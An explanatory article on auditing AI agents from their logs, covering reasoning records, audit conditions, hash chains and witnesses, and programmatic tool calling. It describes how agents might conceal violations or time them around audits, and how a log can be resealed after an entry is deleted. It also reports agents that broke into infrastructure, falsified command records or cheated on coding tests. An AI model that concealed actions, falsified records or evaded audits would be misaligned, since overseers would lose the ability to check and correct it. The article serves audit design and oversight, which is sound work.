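# Auditing AI agents from logged programs and full model responses

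## What an AI agent does and what its log can record

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it use tools to take actions, such as deleting files, sending messages, issuing payments and querying company databases. When an action goes wrong, or someone wants to know how it came about, an auditor has to establish what the agent did, whether the rules allowed it and who is responsible. The auditor does this after the run, using only what was recorded at the time.

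In an AI agent, the model only takes in text (sometimes images too) and produces text. The ordinary code around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls that the model writes and stores the history. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, summarizes this as agent = model + harness and traces the formula's popularity to a series of engineering posts from the software company LangChain early in 2026. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, how to recover from failures and when to stop. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) also describes the harness as "where audit evidence is produced or lost".

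### One short run, step by step

OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, a guide for developers, gives a small example in which a user asks an agent to compare inventory with demand for one product. The developer has given the agent one tool that looks up the units in stock and another that looks up the units customers have requested.

The harness first combines the user's sentence with descriptions of the two tools, any standing instructions from the developer and any earlier exchanges in the conversation, then sends all of it to the model. A log can record all of this, along with the time, the settings and the name of the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a common standard for software logging, has separate fields for the model the developer requested and the model that generated the response, because a general name can refer to a particular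 dated version.

Next the model responds, in this example with a short JavaScript program that calls both tools at once, subtracts the stock from the demand, and sets the shortage to zero if the result is negative. The response reaches the harness as a list of items. One holds the program's code, and two hold the tool calls, each tagged with the identifier of the program that made it. A model that reasons before answering also returns an encrypted reasoning item. The harness can store each item exactly as it arrives.

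OpenAI's servers run the program, but the tools belong to the developer, so the program pauses while the harness runs them. The tools return 42 units in stock and 31 requested. A log can record the arguments, the results, any errors and retries, and the start and finish times at this step, as well as the name of whoever approved the call if the tool is riskier.

The harness returns both results to the program, which resumes and outputs a shortage of zero. The model then writes a closing message to the user, and the harness stops because no tool calls remain.

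The transcript is the ordered record of inputs, responses, tool calls and results. It does not prove that anything happened in the world. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent whose transcript ends with a message that the flight is booked, when the real test is whether the booking database contains a reservation. The audit record is the transcript plus approvals, software versions, database entries and anything else kept about the run.

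### The control program and the unstripped response

Two parts of the audit record are the most useful for explaining a decision. The first is the control program, the code that decides which tools to call, in what order and on what conditions. A developer may have written it in advance as part of the harness, or the model may have written it on the spot, as in the stock example. Anyone who has that program and the two numbers can recompute the answer. Since 31 minus 42 is negative, the shortage is zero. Running a logged program again on its logged inputs is called a replay. A replay can show that the output followed from the code, but not why the model wrote that code.

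Many agents have hardly any control program to log. Anthropic's documentation includes a run in which a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the model reasons, calls a weather tool, receives "20°C, sunny" and answers. The code just runs each tool the model calls and returns the result, until the model makes no more calls. All the choices are made in the model's responses. OpenAI recommends programs for stages with predictable steps, and direct tool calls where each result needs fresh judgement from the model or where an action needs approval. If developers follow that advice, the control program will be least useful for explaining the decisions an auditor is most likely to ask about.

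For those decisions, the auditor needs the other record, the unstripped response, which is a model response stored with all its parts. In Anthropic's programming interface (API), these parts can include a reasoning block, a tool call and ordinary text, along with an identifier, a count of the text processed and the reason the model stopped. The reasoning block is for the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer or action, which many researchers call its chain of thought.

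A company that stores every response unstripped may still have no raw reasoning, which is the reasoning text exactly as the model produced it. The company may instead receive a reasoning summary, usually written by a second model, or encrypted reasoning that only the provider can decrypt.

### Where content goes missing

Content can be lost at three points between the model and the auditor. The first is at the provider, the company that runs the model, which may never hand the content over. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, the readable text in a reasoning block is a summary, and no display setting returns the original. On Anthropic's recent models, even the summary is absent unless the developer asks for it. Patrick McCanna, a user of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, opened the session logs on disk to read the model's reasoning. McCanna's post *The text in Claude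 Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* reports that they contained a 600-character signature, which is the encrypted copy of the reasoning, and no text.

The harness may also discard data it receives, or never request data it could have had. Anthropic's monitoring guide for Claude Code lists the events that the agent can export to a company's own log store. The event for a model response includes only the ordinary text, without reasoning or tool calls. Tool calls have their own events, but these omit the arguments unless an administrator turns them on. The export also omits the user's prompts by default. An option to export whole API responses still removes the reasoning. Anthropic warns that a harness which keeps only blocks labelled "thinking" will silently drop a second type, labelled "redacted_thinking", which contains reasoning that the company has encrypted for safety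 reasons. OpenAI's interface returns the output of code that the model ran, or the results of a file search, only if the developer asks for them in the request.

When a long run makes the input too big, the harness replaces older turns with a summary, a step known as compaction. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test suite, ConPACT, on which compaction preserved on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set. The harness may still have the full conversation on disk, so an auditor could find a user's instruction there and conclude that the model ignored it, when compaction had already removed it from the model's input. To rule this out, the log has to contain the exact input the model received at each step.

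Finally, the log may truncate what it receives. Claude Code's exported events cut long content at 60 kilobytes by default. Tool arguments have much tighter limits of 512 characters for any single value and roughly 4,000 for the whole set. A command of ordinary length fits within these limits, but a file the agent wrote or an email it sent may well be cut off.

An auditor can detect some of these losses but not others. Text cut at the 60-kilobyte limit leaves a flag and its original length, so the auditor can see that some is missing. Withheld reasoning leaves the encrypted copy, which the provider could in principle decrypt. A block dropped by a filter leaves no trace, so the transcript looks complete.

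### Monitoring a run and auditing it

Monitoring means watching a run while it happens, and auditing means examining it afterwards. A monitor can stop a payment before it goes out, but has to decide in moments and without knowing how the run will end. An auditor has time, and usually a complaint to start from, but can use only the evidence that survives. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds two related terms. Accountability is the goal, and means that someone can determine whether the system complied with policy and who bears responsibility. Auditability means that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible.

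Their running example is an office agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it for an employee. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Suppose the log shows the database query and the sent email, but not that a policy check blocked an earlier attempt and that the agent then changed the wording, tried again and got a person's approval. Without a record of those events, the auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from a successful attempt to get round the policy.

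Logs that are good enough for debugging often fail in this way. Shah and Kathrotia report on a study that ran existing agent logs through an automatic checker for rules about sequences of events, such as "no transfer without prior approval". The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the checker could do little more than flag risky types of action, and it flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. A recorded approval can also be vague. When Claude Code allows a tool call without asking the user, its log gives the source of the approval as "config". This could mean a rule in the user's own settings, a company policy, a permission from earlier in the session or one of several other cases, and the event does not identify which one applied. There is a separate theory of what a record must contain before an audit can reach a verdict.

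People copy an agent's output into tickets, reports and emails, but they rarely include the identifiers and timestamps. An auditor who starts from such a copy may not be able to find the run that produced it.

### What happened, and why

A good log records what happened. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracing methods, distinguishes this from what depended on what, which a list of events in time order does not establish. The tags in the stock example, which tie each tool call to the program that made it, record one such dependency. Records of events and dependencies still do not give the agent's reasons. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, argue that reasons cannot in general be recovered from saved execution state, the kind of snapshot a harness can use to resume an interrupted run. They propose storing intent, observation and inference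 as separate fields at every step. This would make reasons easier to search, but if the model fills in the fields, they are more written reasoning and are open to the same doubts as the rest of it.

An auditor can instead build an explanation afterwards and test it against the log. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) takes each requirement of a task, infers from the agent's next action whether the agent treated that requirement as met, and then checks the log for evidence that it was met. Every claim that a requirement was met must cite a log entry. This can expose an agent that proceeded as though a test had passed when no test had run. The explanation is still inferred from behaviour, so the true cause inside the model could be different.

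An agent's written reasoning is the nearest thing to a statement of its reasons from the moment of decision. The faithfulness of this reasoning is how far it reflects what actually produced the decision, and nobody can determine that from the text alone. Because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write every audit entry to a store that the agent cannot alter.

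### Reasons to keep less

An auditor would like to keep everything, because nobody knows in advance which details will matter in a dispute, but other people have good reasons to object. Users put private matters into prompts. Third parties, like the customers in the email example, appear in an agent's records without having dealt with it. OpenTelemetry warns that message content is likely to include personal information, and requires developers to opt in to recording it. Nian and colleagues concede that thorough audit records can conflict with data-minimisation rules such as those in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and they do not establish which privacy measures would leave a record good enough to audit. Providers also have an interest in keeping raw reasoning confidential. Anthropic cites preventing misuse as a reason, and some of its models may refuse requests to reproduce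 their reasoning in the answer.

OpenAI offers zero data retention to organisations that do not want it to keep their data. It sends these customers the model's reasoning in encrypted form so that they can continue a conversation. The customers hold a record they cannot read, and OpenAI, the only company that can read it, has agreed not to keep a copy.

Engineering can resolve part of the conflict. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing fixed identifiers as keyed hashes, which are short fingerprints that let someone with the key confirm a match without the log exposing the original. They also suggest moving full text to an encrypted or access-controlled store. These measures limit who can see the data, but they don't help when the auditor needs to read a passage that someone else wants kept private.

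Several kinds of evidence help show how far stored records can support an audit. Theory can establish which facts a record needs before anyone can decide whether a run broke a rule, but not whether real systems record them. System designs show that a given log is possible to build and often how much overhead it adds, though mostly on tests the designers chose. Provider documentation is the most direct source on what customers receive, but providers have an interest in how they describe their products, and the details change between models. Only experiments can measure whether written reasoning reflects what drove a decision, or whether reviewers catch more with fuller records, and their results may not carry over to other models and tasks. Incident investigations show how people used stored runs after something went wrong, but the cases are few and not a random sample. Statutes and court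 rulings determine what someone must keep or disclose, which may be more or less than an auditor needs.

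## Theory: what a record must contain before an audit can reach a verdict

The finding that an agent broke a rule is only part of a verdict. Nian and colleagues write a full verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action in question, c is its context, ν is the finding (comply or violate) under a stated rule, r is whoever or whatever was responsible, and σ is the record's protection against tampering. Each part depends on a different condition, and each condition has two measures.

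| Condition | Auditor's question | Is the evidence there? | How good is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record | Average share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record shows | Total length of the missing phases |
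| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can settle | Delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started the task | Average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Strength of protection, on a four-level scale | Time it takes to verify the record |

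The paired measures detect different faults. A log that lists every database query but omits the arguments scores 100% for including actions and close to zero for describing them in detail. A phase is a run of consecutive steps of the same kind, such as retrying or waiting for approval. A record that shows 90% of the phases may be missing one step or a thousand, because phases vary in length.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if it meets a threshold on seven of these ten measures. The other three (delay, chain length and verification time) measure an audit's quality rather than whether one is possible. They do not say where to set the thresholds, so for now the definition is more useful as a checklist than as a pass-or-fail test. They also do not formally prove that the five conditions are enough. They argue that each condition can fail while the others hold, and that other candidates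 either reduce to one of the five or, like privacy, limit how an audit can be designed.

The framework covers actions that a rule might govern, such as tool calls, file operations, approvals and delegations. It does not require a record to contain written reasoning, and it leaves out the model's internal states. A company that receives no raw reasoning could therefore still reach a full verdict on whether its agent broke a rule about actions, though the verdict would not cover why the agent did it.

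### One missing field

The framework covers only structural rules, which are rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". The result of checking a record against one is comply, violate, or undecidable because the record lacks something the rule depends on.

Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers, but a manager must approve each payment beforehand. The log records the time, supplier, amount and bank's reply for every tool call, but has no field for approval. On Monday the agent pays a supplier $900 after a manager approves the payment. On Tuesday it pays the same supplier another $900 without approval. The two log entries are identical except for the time. A checker cannot tell from these entries which payment was approved, and if it passes both or fails both, it is wrong about one of them. Logging more tool calls would not help, because the extra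 entries would also lack an approval field.

The general proof starts from the set of fields that each structural rule requires. An auditor can decide a rule only if the records of all the steps that could bear on it, including any approval steps, together contain every field in that set. If a required field is missing from all of those steps, the rule is undecidable, and so is every other rule that needs the field. In the payments example, the company also could not check a rule that nobody may approve their own request, or a rule that approvals expire after a day.

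The formal definition is a little too strict. If only payments above $500 needed approval, a complete log with a single payment of $40 would show that the rule was followed, even without an approval field. Yet the rule would still count as undecidable under the definition.

Adding the field later doesn't help audit past runs unless the approvals left a trace elsewhere, such as in the manager's email, that the auditor can match to the payments. A blank field is also ambiguous, because it could mean that nobody approved the payment or that the harness failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary to tell these cases apart, and leave this as an open problem.

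Many rules that matter to companies are not structural. For example, someone has to read what an agent disclosed to judge whether it included "information that could identify the customer", because no single field is enough to decide this.

### Events beyond tool calls

A log of tool calls leaves out more than approvals. Shah and Kathrotia look for the other omissions by tracing data through the harness. They distinguish four places where an agent's data can sit: the model's current input, the session history, a memory that lasts across sessions, and the outside environment of files, web pages and applications. They specify what to record at each of eight transfers.

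| Transfer | What can go wrong | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: a tool result or web page enters the input | It contains planted instructions | Source, trust label and hash of each piece of text |
| Context assembly: the harness loads rule files, tool descriptions and memories | The files state rules that no code enforces | Hashes of what it loaded, and which memories it admitted |
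| Compaction: a summary replaces older turns | The summary drops a user's constraint | Constraints kept and dropped, with a pointer to the full text |
| Memory write | The agent stores false or planted content | Source, writer and result of any check |
| Consolidation: the harness merges memories | A claim survives but the limits on its use do not | Source entries, authority label and revoked entries |
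| Action | The agent does something unauthorised | Arguments, time, approval and how often the agent has used that approval |
| Rollback: the harness restores an earlier state | It restores some stores but not others | Identifiers of every restored snapshot, and effects already committed |
| Delegation: a sub-agent takes over a task | Errors spread from one agent to the next | Task, permissions passed on and result returned |

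Only the action row resembles an ordinary tool-call log, and even that row includes a count of uses, which such logs usually lack. An agent that retries a step or resumes after a crash can act several times on one approval. In the payments example, a log could list a valid approval beside each of two payments when the manager had agreed to only one.

After a rollback, even a careful log may not explain an agent's decisions. To save time, the server that runs the model may keep intermediate results from text it has already processed. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, results left over from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. An auditor needs a log of the exact input at each step to detect losses from compaction, but that log would not explain those decisions. Shah and Kathrotia expect the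 problem mainly on servers that hold a session open over several turns. If a commercial provider hides this part of its system, the harness can only record that the information was unavailable.

They built a recorder for all eight transfers and tested it on 240 runs. Half were harmless, and half contained a planted fault from one of six families, such as a dropped constraint or a reused approval. A log of tool calls alone exposed 20 of the 120 faults. Records in OpenTelemetry's format exposed 28, but also led to false alarms on 42 harmless runs because they held no lasting record of approvals. The full set of transfer records exposed 118 faults with no false alarms, and allowed 118 to be traced to the exact step where they began. Without the links between pieces of text and their sources, only 58 could be traced this way.

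Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults to match the transfers they record, so their test shows what tool-call logs can miss, but not how often such faults occur in real use. The records are small and quick to make, at about 524 bytes each and a median of 12 to 82 microseconds per transfer. Checking whether a summary has kept a constraint in different words takes more computation because it requires another call to a model.

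### Hash chains and outside witnesses

A complete record is of little use if someone can rewrite it afterwards. Nian and colleagues describe four levels of protection against this. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry undetected. A level 1 store is append-only, so it accepts new entries but no deletions or reordering. Level 2 links the entries with hashes. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it.

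A hash, or fingerprint, changes if even one character of the data changes, and nobody can feasibly find other data that gives the same one. In a hash chain, every entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash covers both that and its contents. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
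| 1 | Manager approves $500 for Acme | none | 3f1c |
| 2 | Agent pays Acme $5,000 | 3f1c | 9a40 |
| 3 | Agent reports the invoice as settled | 9a40 | c27e |

Suppose someone changes the $5,000 in entry 2 to $500. An auditor who recomputes that entry's hash now gets, say, 51d8. Entry 3 still contains 9a40, so the hashes don't match and the auditor knows that someone has tampered with the log.

A more careful person deletes entry 2, sets the last entry's previous hash to 3f1c, and recomputes the last entry's own hash, which becomes 70b5. The log now has two entries, an approval and a report that the invoice is settled. Every link is valid, even though the record of the payment is missing.

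Anyone who can write to the store can delete entries and recompute the hashes, because the method for computing them is public. Signatures make this harder because resealing an entry then requires the signing key, but a company that holds its own key can sign the shortened log again. Cutting entries off the end does not require the key, because the remaining entries keep their valid signatures. A higher level therefore does not always give more protection. A hash chain in an ordinary editable file counts as level 2, yet it allows a deletion that a level 1 store would prevent.

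An outside witness can help the auditor detect a resealed or shortened log. After entry 3, the harness sends the number of entries and the latest hash (3 and c27e) to a separate organisation, which stores them where the company cannot change them. The auditor later checks the log against the stored count and hash. The resealed log (two entries, ending in 70b5) does not match, and neither does a log with its last entry cut off (two entries, ending in 9a40). If the genuine log has since grown to fifty entries, the auditor recomputes the chain as far as entry 3 and should get c27e. The witness does not need the log's contents, so the method is also useful for confidential records.

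A witness can protect only what it has already received. Someone could still delete entries written since the last report, so the harness has to report often. A witness also can't show that the harness failed to log an event or logged it falsely. For the same reason, signing an old log today doesn't show whether anyone altered it earlier.

Shah and Kathrotia describe a system, the Agent Flight Recorder, that can post its hashes to a public ledger, with the ledger acting as the witness. On synthetic workloads, the system detected edits, deletions and reordering. They assume an attacker who controls what the agent reads but cannot touch the harness or the log store, and they explicitly exclude an operator who can rewrite the store. That assumption is reasonable when a company is investigating its own agent, but not when a customer or a court suspects the company, because the main worry is then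 that the company rewrote the log.

### How close existing systems come

Nian and colleagues report three sets of measurements, all from tools that members of their group built.

Nian and colleagues use a scan of the source code of six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, to argue that existing agents are not ready for audits. The scanner reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Nearly two thirds concerned tools that accept input from the model without validating it. They reason that such tools cannot produce trustworthy records of what the agent did. This is indirect evidence at best, because the scanner looked for security flaws, not missing log fields. A project could have many such flaws and still log every call in full. Some of the findings may also be false alarms, since only 134 were in the highest confidence tier. A later version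 of the scanner reported 680 findings in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and automatic sorting dismissed 615 of them as likely false positives.

The evidence on speed is better, and it supports the claim that strong logging need not slow an agent down. Their system, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. These figures exclude the time a person takes to approve a call. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, but this is weak evidence about attackers who adapt to it. Its records identify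 the component that made a call but not the whole chain of delegation behind it, so it only partly meets the responsibility condition.

The third set of measurements concerns runs whose logs are missing. The method adds a faint statistical signal to each agent's choice of words, which an auditor with the right key can later use to work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a harder test that stripped out all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to 21.5–24.5%, compared with at most about 4% for the other methods tested. Blind guessing among four to six agents would be right 17–25% of the time, so the method did no better than chance if the measure is simple accuracy. The other methods' scores are well below chance, which suggests that the measure is stricter than that.

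At best, this method can identify who wrote a text, but not whether anyone approved a payment. It works only if someone set up the signal before the run. Nian and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who tries to remove the signal, and they have not yet audited a deployed system from record to verdict.

### When the agent expects an audit

An agent may also change its behaviour because it expects someone to check. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyses this using the economics of law enforcement. In its theory, an agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding it, for example by rewriting a command history. The provider commits in advance to a random audit scheme and sets the penalty in the agent's training objective.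 The agent knows the audit probabilities and does whatever scores best under that objective.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, an agent loses 100 points if it is caught in a violation. An audit always finds a violation that the agent doesn't conceal. If the agent conceals it, the agent loses 4 points and the chance of detection falls to 20%. Agent A gains 10 points from a violation and agent B gains 5. Complying earns nothing extra.

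| Agent and share of runs audited | Violate openly | Violate and conceal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 4% | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 − 0.8 = 5.2 | Violate openly |
| A, 8% | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 4 − 1.6 = 4.4 | Violate and conceal |
| B, 4% | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 4 − 0.8 = 0.2 | Violate openly |
| B, 8% | 5 − 8 = −3 | 5 − 4 − 1.6 = −0.6 | Comply |

Doubling the audits deters B but leads A to conceal its violations, so the chance of catching A on any one run falls from 4% to 1.6%. A company that counted only the violations it caught could overestimate the improvement.

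To deter A as well, the provider could audit 30% of runs, or raise the penalty to 1,000 points and audit only 3%. Raising the penalty this far is often impossible with people, who can lose only what they have, but a provider can write any number into an agent's objective. Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent if the provider can scale up the penalty, the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, and the agent cannot find out beforehand whether the provider will audit it.

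The example also shows why the last two conditions matter. If A could erase all the evidence for 4 points, it would gain 6 points from every violation, however large the penalty and however frequent the audits. If A could instead spend 3 points to learn whether a run would be audited, it would commit violations only on the other runs. It would never be penalized, and it would gain points on average as long as audits covered less than 70% of runs.

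Keeping logs outside the agent's reach helps preserve the evidence. Where an agent can still erase evidence easily, Gans and Holden recommend making concealment harder or reducing what the agent gains from a violation, for instance by giving it credit for stopping. If a task has no authorised solution, and the agent gets nothing for stopping and can lose only the task reward, it has no reason to avoid a violation that has no other downside. They apply the theory to a July 2026 incident in which agents under test at OpenAI broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and some tried to falsify their command records. They think the evidence of the main violation held up, and they attribute the failures to a penalty that was too small and a grading method that was fixed in advance.

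The theory depends on the agent responding to penalties as intended. Gans and Holden caution that a penalty on paper may not change how an agent ranks its options, and that an agent using the provider's resources to conceal its actions may give up nothing of its own. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested models that could cheat to pass coding tests. In its registered study, a stated threat of review deterred only one of the models, while a single sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them. A theory based only on gains and penalties would not predict this difference.

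## System designs: what a logged control program shows

An auditor can learn more from a log when a program chooses a series of the agent's actions than when the model chooses each one separately. The logged code contains the rule that connects the actions, so the auditor can read and test it. When the model chooses each action, the log lists the actions but not the rule.

### From one call at a time to a program

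ReAct, a 2022 method that became the usual way to build an agent, has the model write out its reasoning, call one tool, read the result and then choose its next action. CodeAct, from 2024, lets the model write Python as its action, so a single response can contain several calls and some arithmetic. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) illustrates the difference with a task that asks for the circumference of a circle of radius 7 and the area of a square of side 5. A model that calls tools one at a time writes two separate calls, while a model that writes code puts both in one short script.

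The large providers now offer this as a feature. OpenAI released Programmatic Tool Calling, the source of the stock example, with the GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026 (*Changelog*, 2026). OpenAI's *model guidance* also lists it for GPT-6. Anthropic has a version in which the model writes Python.

One attraction is cost. With direct calls, every tool result goes into the model's context (the text it receives as input) and stays there. In the notation of *ProgAgent* (2026), slightly simplified, the length of the context after T calls is

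L(T) = L(0) + Σ (length of call + length of result),

with the sum running over all T calls. With a program, the results go into the program's variables, and the context grows only by the program itself and whatever it prints. Anthropic gives the example of checking whether 20 employees have kept to their budgets. Direct calls take 20 rounds with the model and bring thousands of expense lines into its context. A single script does all 20 lookups and returns only the employees who overspent. In Anthropic's internal tests, the method cut billed input by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. On a customer-service benchmark where each turn needed only one or two calls, it raised costs by about 8% and left scores unchanged.

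### OpenAI's record, item by item

In the stock example, a program looks up stock and demand for one product and works out the shortage. OpenAI documents five kinds of item that such a run leaves behind.

| Item | Where it comes from | Main contents | What an auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | The model | JavaScript code, an identifier, an opaque fingerprint | The rule for this run |
| Function call (one per tool call) | The running program | Tool name, arguments, its own identifier, a caller field | What the program asked for |
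| Function call output | The developer's harness | The tool's result, with the call's identifier and caller field copied across | The numbers the program worked on |
| Program output | OpenAI's servers | The result, the program's identifier, a status of completed or incomplete | What the program passed to the model |
| Message | The model | Text for the user | What the user read |

The caller field links each call to the program that made it. If two programs in one run had queried the same product, the field would show which program made each query.

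The harness sends tool results to OpenAI, while everything else in the table arrives in OpenAI's responses. A company that stores only those responses will have the program, the calls and any encrypted reasoning, but may lack the tool results. It needs to store its requests too.

OpenAI uses the fingerprint to resume or replay a program after a pause. A customer can store the fingerprint and send it back, but it is opaque, so the customer cannot use it to check whether the logged code has been altered. In OpenAI's documentation, "replay" often means sending earlier items back so that a conversation can continue. An auditor's replay instead reruns the code on logged results. It should never call the real tools, because that could repeat a payment or return today's stock instead of the stock at the time of the original run.

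### Auditing the stock example

An auditor starts by matching the identifiers. Both calls list the program as their caller and contain "sku_123", the product the user asked about. One call returned 42 units in stock, and the other returned 31 units requested. The program's output has the status "completed".

Next, the auditor replays the calculation. The relevant line of code is `Math.max(demand.requested_units - stock.available_units, 0)`. The logged numbers give max(31 − 42, 0) = max(−11, 0) = 0, which matches the program's output. The auditor then checks that the model's message to the user also reports a shortage of zero, because the model writes that message freely and could misreport the result.

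The auditor can also test the rule by changing an input. With a demand of 50, the program gives max(50 − 42, 0) = 8, so the agent would have reported a shortage if there had been one.

Now suppose the model had written the subtraction the wrong way round, as stock minus demand. The program would report a shortage of 11.

| Stock | Demand | Correct program | Reversed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 31 | 0 | 11 |
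| 42 | 50 | 8 | 0 |
| 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who saw only "shortage: 11" would have no reason to doubt it and might order 11 units the company doesn't need. The code makes the mistake obvious. It also shows that the mistake is worse than one wrong answer, because the same program would report no shortage at all if demand were 50.

OpenAI's own example is less vulnerable than this because the developer's instructions require the program to output both inputs along with the shortage. A careful reader who saw 42 in stock, 31 requested and a shortage of 11 would notice the contradiction. But few readers could check a program that joins and filters thousands of rows this way.

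The developer's instructions also help the auditor decide who is responsible for an error. In the example, they give the formula as requested units minus available units, with a floor of zero. The model made the error if the instructions are right and the code reverses the subtraction, but the developer made it if the instructions already contain the reversed formula.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's record has much the same structure. One block holds the Python code, and each tool call has a caller field that points back to that block. A result block holds the program's printed output, any error messages and a return code. The response gives the identifier of the container, the isolated environment where the code runs, instead of a fingerprint.

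Programs are harder to replay when their environment keeps files or variables from earlier runs. OpenAI starts every program in a fresh environment with no direct network access, no general file system and no memory of earlier programs, so an auditor needs little more than the code and the tool results. Anthropic's version lets developers reuse a container across requests. A second program may then depend on a file that the first one left behind, and an auditor with only the second program cannot rerun it. *I-PTC* (2026) uses an environment like a notebook, in which the model runs part of a program, inspects the output and continues with the same variables. This lets the model recover from errors, but an auditor has to replay all the parts in order. Anthropic keeps container data for at most 30 days, so the harness has to save any files that a later audit might need.

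Two details of Anthropic's format could mislead an auditor. The caller field always gives the same version of the code execution tool, whichever version the developer asked for, so the true version appears only in the request. In Anthropic's example of a tool that times out, the return code is 0, which usually means success, and the error appears only in the field for error messages.

Some of the answer can also come from outside the program. In another of Anthropic's examples, a program prints a company's top five customers with the revenue from each, and the model then tells the user that they brought in a total of $167,500. That total is correct (45,000 + 38,000 + 32,000 + 28,500 + 24,000), but the model did the addition itself, so replaying the program would not have caught an error in the total.

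### Results the model never sees

In both designs, the tool results go to the program instead of the model's context. A log of the exact input the model received at each step therefore leaves out the data the answer depends on, whereas with direct calls the same log would contain every result the model used.

One of Anthropic's sample programs fetches a server's log, picks out the lines that contain "ERROR", and prints the number of errors and the last ten of them. If the first of thirty errors caused a fault, the model would not receive that line, even though the program had fetched it. As with compaction, the auditor needs the model's exact input as well as the stored tool results. Otherwise, the auditor might conclude that the model ignored a line it never received.

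A harness that runs the tools itself can easily store the results, because they all pass through it. When the provider runs a tool, the harness can store only what the provider returns.

The code can also explain why something is absent from a log. Another sample program checks three servers in turn and stops at the first healthy one. If it stopped at the second server, the log has no entry for the third. An auditor with the code can tell that the third call was never made, rather than made and not recorded. A third program reads a file in full if its size is under 10,000 and otherwise reads only a summary. From the code and the logged size, an auditor can tell which text the agent had.

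### Approvals and writes

OpenAI advises using direct calls for actions that need approval and, by default, for all writes (actions that change something, such as payments and deletions), "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". For example, if a program pays every overdue invoice, its code shows neither the number of invoices nor the amounts, because the program looks them up as it runs. A manager who approves the program approves a rule without seeing the payments. With direct calls, the model writes out each payment before it is made, so the manager approves a particular amount for a particular supplier, and the log can link that approval to that payment.

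A harness can still ask for approval in the middle of a program, since the program pauses whenever it calls a tool that the developer runs. OpenAI tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of each call and to require approval for high-impact actions, even when a program makes the call. In Anthropic's version, slow approvals can cause problems because the code stops waiting for a result after about four minutes and the model typically tries the call again. If a manager took five minutes to approve a payment, the harness could receive two requests for it and might pay both.

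Developers can also restrict which tools a program may call, and can reserve a tool for programs. OpenAI's documentation states that only a program can call a reserved tool. Anthropic's makes the weaker claim that the model "is guided to" call the tool from a program. A harness that relies on the restriction should therefore check the caller field on every call.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) turns some of these concerns into rules that a checker can apply to a stored run. The developer declares in advance what each tool does and what it affects. The checker then replays the run against those declarations and tests three rules. Every destructive call must follow a proposal that the user confirmed. The agent must not repeat a write if doing it twice has a different effect from doing it once. Before each write, the agent must have read the state that the write changes.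 The checker depends on accurate declarations, so if a developer wrongly declares a deletion tool harmless, the run will pass.

### Control flow fixed by developers

When a model writes the control program, an auditor has to read a new one for every run. People can review a program once if a developer writes it in advance, and each run then needs to record only the program version, the inputs and any model responses.

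Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, describe a system of this kind at Alibaba. A developer writes the whole procedure as code, which calls the model only at set points, for tasks such as explaining an error log. One of their programs diagnoses servers that have run out of memory. One step copies the server's memory to a file, which briefly freezes the server, so the code blocks that step until the server has stopped receiving users' traffic. Qiu and colleagues report roughly six incidents per quarter of memory being copied on a live server before they added the check, and none afterwards. This is a before-and-after comparison at one company, but the mechanism is simple enough to be believable. The check also lets an auditor quickly determine whether the agent could have frozen a live server, provided that the check ran and had correct information about the traffic.

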